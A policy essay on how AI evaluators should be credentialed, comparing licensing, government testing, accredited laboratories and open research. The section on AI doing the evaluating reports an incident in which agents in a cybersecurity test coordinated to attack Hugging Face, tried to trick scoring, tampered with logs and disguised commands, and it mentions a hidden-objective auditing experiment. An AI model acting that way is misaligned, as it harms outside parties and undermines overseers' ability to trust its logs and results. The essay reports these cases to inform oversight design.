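A shortage of evaluators would matter more than their price, and American medicine is a warning. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes figures showing that the US population grew by 50 per cent between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at schools awarding the main medical degree grew by 34 per cent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some rejected applicants would have made bad doctors, but almost certainly not all of them.

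The earlier estimate for frontier AI was that 120 people could write 12 reports a year. If a new exam excluded 40 of them, the other 80 could write eight. If each of the 12 systems has one serious fault and the original teams catch 60 per cent of faults, they catch about seven. The smaller profession would have to catch 90 per cent of the faults in its eight systems to do as well. A lower rate would be enough only if the law held back the other four systems until somebody had examined them.

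Existing practitioners may still favour a ban. The blog calls this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that supported restrictions on alcohol in America, one on principle and the other for profit. Licensing AI evaluators could draw support both from people worried about catastrophe and from firms that already hold the right certificates. The firms' support is a good reason not to let incumbents write the entry rules alone, but it does not make the people worried about catastrophe wrong.

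### Where licensing has saved lives

The best counterexample is the licensing of midwives in the early twentieth century. Even the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, accepts in *Steep Consumer and Economic Costs With Limited Benefits* that there is evidence that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers and infants. Mark Anderson and three colleagues compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. They estimated that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by 6 to 7 per cent.

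There is also evidence that customers value licensing. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* estimates that customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offsets about 80 per cent of the price increase. After counting the cost of training and the jobs lost, it still finds an average loss equal to 12 per cent of the value that an occupation creates for workers and customers. The average covers only occupations that some states license more heavily than others, so it excludes jobs such as surgery that every state licenses.

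AI evaluation is more like midwifery in 1910 than driving for Uber. A passenger knows whether the driver braked too hard, so ratings are a reasonable measure of the service, but a developer might give an evaluator five stars because her tests were easy. Studies based on customer ratings are therefore weak evidence about evaluation, where the main risk is to people who never see the report. However, licensing midwives helped mothers because health officials knew some things that every midwife should do, such as washing her hands, and there is less agreed knowledge on which to test evaluators.

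A milder remedy is to protect only the title. In Britain only people on a statutory register may call themselves architects, but anyone may design a building. A protected title of "registered AI auditor" would help honest clients find competent people without banning anyone else from the work. But like a voluntary certificate, it would not stop a developer from hiring someone unregistered.

To address that problem, the law could restrict who may sign certain reports, as it does for pension valuations, and still let anyone do the testing. For example, a regulator could accept a safety report on a frontier model only from an approved evaluator, while students, rivals and reporters could still test the same model.

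### Faults that outsiders find

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student, and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems for classifying people's gender from photographs, though the companies had not hired them to do so. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

Students also exposed a weakness in New York City's law on auditing hiring tools. In a study published in 2024, 155 of them looked for the bias audits that the law requires employers to post. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted one. The others may not have been breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An auditor hired to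 test one tool would have had no reason to count the employers who never hired one.

People who work in the field mostly want to keep outsiders involved. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, draws on a survey of 152 people who audit algorithms or do related work, and on interviews with ten leading figures. It recommends directly involving the people most likely to suffer harm. Victor Ojewale and colleagues later interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed the available software. They found plenty of tools for measuring a system's performance, but thought the field needed more help discovering harms. Neither study measures what share of faults paid auditors miss, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

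Evaluating an AI system may require knowledge that has little to do with AI. An expert quoted by Fathom stresses that evaluation takes "a lot of domain expertise". A nurse might notice that a chatbot's advice on insulin is dangerous, and a blind user might find that a safety warning never reaches her screen reader. If evaluators had to pass an auditing exam, people like these probably wouldn't study for it.

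### Permission to test and the means to do it

Allowing outsiders to test AI systems does not give them the means to do so. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve AI evaluation projects concerned with African languages, users or institutions. They distinguished control of the design (what to test and how) from control of the infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to models).

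African teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. Only two projects reached high independence, and both controlled design and infrastructure. One, on judging sentiment in South African languages, used university computers supplemented by rented ones, had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label data. A licence that cost thousands of pounds could easily have stopped it. The paper acknowledges that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because it counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

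The paper also looked at three joint exercises by ten government AI institutes. In the most recent, Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the records, the lead institutes ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada, which is much richer than Kenya, has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice these errors therefore had little control over the scoring.

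This complicates a popular compromise, in which uncredentialed experts work under an accountable lead who signs the report. The compromise is sensible for a large audit, since one person has to answer for the whole and few specialists would want to. However, a community group working under an approved auditor would be in much the same position as Kenya's institute. The group could suggest tests, but the auditor would decide how to score them and whether to include them in the report. Bogen (2025) argues that assessors need freedom over their scope and findings. Outsiders would have that freedom only if they could also test and publish on their own.

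### Who signs when AI does the evaluating

AI systems now do much of the reading in some evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate through a message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three human investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI. They had around 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. If each transcript took an hour, which is probably optimistic, the three would have needed 54 eight-hour days to read the transcripts alone.

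They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automated classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with logs that they combined the two categories. Some of the evidence was also false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command, though only on a small scale.

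OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* includes a report that the investigation used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Such a model might share the attackers' blind spots. There is no evidence that this distorted METR's conclusions, but certifying the three investigators would not have ruled out such distortion.

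A human credential could show that an evaluator knew how to check an AI system's reading of the evidence, but not that she had read the evidence herself. To check the system, she might hide 50 doctored transcripts among the real ones. If the system finds 40, it has missed one in five, so if it also reports 80 genuine cases, the true number is probably nearer 100. This estimate holds only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. She would also need to record which model she used and what instructions she gave it, so that another evaluator could repeat the analysis.

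ACCA's *AI Assessments* argues that professionals should lead this work because technology can't reflect or ask whether something is right. ACCA's members would benefit from such a rule, and the argument will get weaker if AI systems become better at spotting mistakes than the people supervising them. A better reason to require a human signature is that an AI system cannot pay a fine or lose a career.

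But a signature gives little assurance if the signatory can't realistically check the work. A partner who has an afternoon to approve 1,300 machine-written summaries is there mainly to take the blame. British actuaries already remain responsible for work they do with AI, and may have to reject a model they can't understand. An equivalent rule for evaluators would let the lead refuse to sign until she had tested the agents herself. Part of its purpose would be to slow the work down.

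### Government evaluators

Governments could do the most important tests themselves instead of licensing others to do them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments do this work themselves. Eight were American, including aircraft safety, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

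An audit can be divided into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

Public bodies generally did more where the potential harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, a company's claims were expensive to verify and the audit involved sensitive information. Each condition makes independence more valuable. A government evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, and its staff can hold security clearances. Where less is at stake, a private market can usually respond faster and at lower cost.

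Public bodies also did more in industries with few companies. Economists measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Stein and colleagues classed the nuclear case, with a score of 1,500, as highly concentrated. Six frontier developers of equal size would score about 1,667 (6 × 16.67²). A public evaluator is more practical when there are few developers, because it has fewer systems to test.

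They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially "white-box" tests, which let the evaluator examine a model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which give partial access. Under public supervision, private auditors could handle company governance, security and "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

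The recommendation is reasonable, but the nine cases support it less than they appear to. The study shows who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whether the audits work. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting news search results to gauge public concern. A regime that looks public on paper can still depend heavily on the company, as happened in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes then crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

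Government evaluators can also be hard to hold to account. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected in September that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems was confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether reviewers followed rules they can't read. Voters can hold ministers to account for a single bad test only very indirectly. After Equitable Life, the government eventually set aside £1.5 billion of taxpayers' money for policyholders.

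Tests of dangerous abilities require some secrecy, but a government body could still publish its procedures, the number of systems it had tested and how often developers fixed the problems it found. It could give details of particular weaknesses to a legislative committee whose members had security clearance.

Public and private evaluators can complement each other. interface's *Position Statement* urges the EU to fund a market of outside assessors and to explore expanding government testing. If a public body does some tests itself, its staff are more likely to notice when a private report is poor.

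### Accredited laboratories

Accrediting firms and laboratories has an advantage over credentialing individuals, because the accreditor can test the whole operation, including its software. Many laboratories that test food, water or blood take part in *proficiency testing*, in which an outside body sends them all the same sample and compares their results. A laboratory that keeps getting the wrong answer can lose its accreditation, even if its staff are well qualified.

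An accreditor could do the same with AI. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, had no access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its training data. One experiment is a small basis for a national scheme, but it shows that a planted fault can distinguish between teams. It also shows that an accreditor would have to give every laboratory the same access, because otherwise the results might reflect differences in access rather than skill.

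Proficiency tests would apply to automated evaluators as easily as to human ones. They might also help small outsiders, since a university group could prove itself by finding the fault, without years of approved work experience. Their main weakness is that a laboratory could put its best people on the test and its worst on ordinary clients, so the accreditor should disguise some test samples as ordinary jobs.

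### Open access for researchers

The most open alternative is to let any competent researcher examine AI systems and publish the results. Software security already works partly like this. According to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Google alone paid outside researchers $12 million in a year for finding flaws in its software. People who find other kinds of AI flaw usually are not paid, and few companies actively protect them, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

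Open access works well for faults that many people might find by chance, but it usually begins too late to influence a release. None of the African projects had documented access to a model before its release or to the internal workings of a proprietary system. Developers also have a fair reason not to give everyone who asks a model that might help design a pathogen.

Technology may ease this conflict somewhat. In a pilot described by MINT Research, an outside evaluator could test a model without Google seeing the test prompts. This stops a developer from preparing for the questions, but someone must still choose which researchers get access. A public body could do so through an open competition, so that a developer could not exclude its critics.

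The alternatives differ in who takes responsibility for a bad evaluation:

| Arrangement | Who is answerable | To whom | Main penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed profession | A licensed individual | The professional body | Loss of the right to practise | Excludes useful outsiders |
| Government evaluators | The agency and its head | Ministers, legislators and sometimes the courts | Dismissal or loss of powers | Secrecy and political pressure |
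| Accredited firms and laboratories | The organisation | The accreditor | Loss of accreditation | Careless staff can move elsewhere |
| Open research | The researcher | Her employer, editors and readers | Retraction, lost reputation or lost access | Little access before release |

### Choosing between them

CDT's 2026 work suggests conditions that any of these arrangements should meet. CDT warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT also values outside assessment because it brings in a wider range of expertise and reduces conflicts of interest.

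A closed profession does badly at finding neglected harms, because its members would mostly test what paying clients asked about. Government evaluators might have the same weakness. An agency concerned with national security will probably test carefully whether a system helps with cyberattacks, and less carefully whether it treats job applicants unfairly. Accreditation could end up protecting companies if a certificate also shielded them from lawsuits. Open research is the best safeguard against all three of these problems, but nobody has a duty to do it, so important systems may go untested.

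It therefore makes sense to reserve very little evaluation work. A government body could carry out or directly supervise the few tests that need secret information or deep access to a dangerous model. An approved person at an accredited organisation could sign the other reports that the law requires. Anyone should be free to do the rest, including repeating the government body's tests where possible and criticising the signed reports.

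The wording of the law would matter a great deal, because a ban on "evaluating AI systems" without a licence could cover a newspaper that asked a chatbot a hundred questions about an election, while a rule about who may sign a particular statutory report would not. Even with the narrower rule, legislators should add an explicit clause that people without a licence may test any system they can lawfully use and publish what they find. Otherwise, developers' lawyers would argue that the law forbids this.
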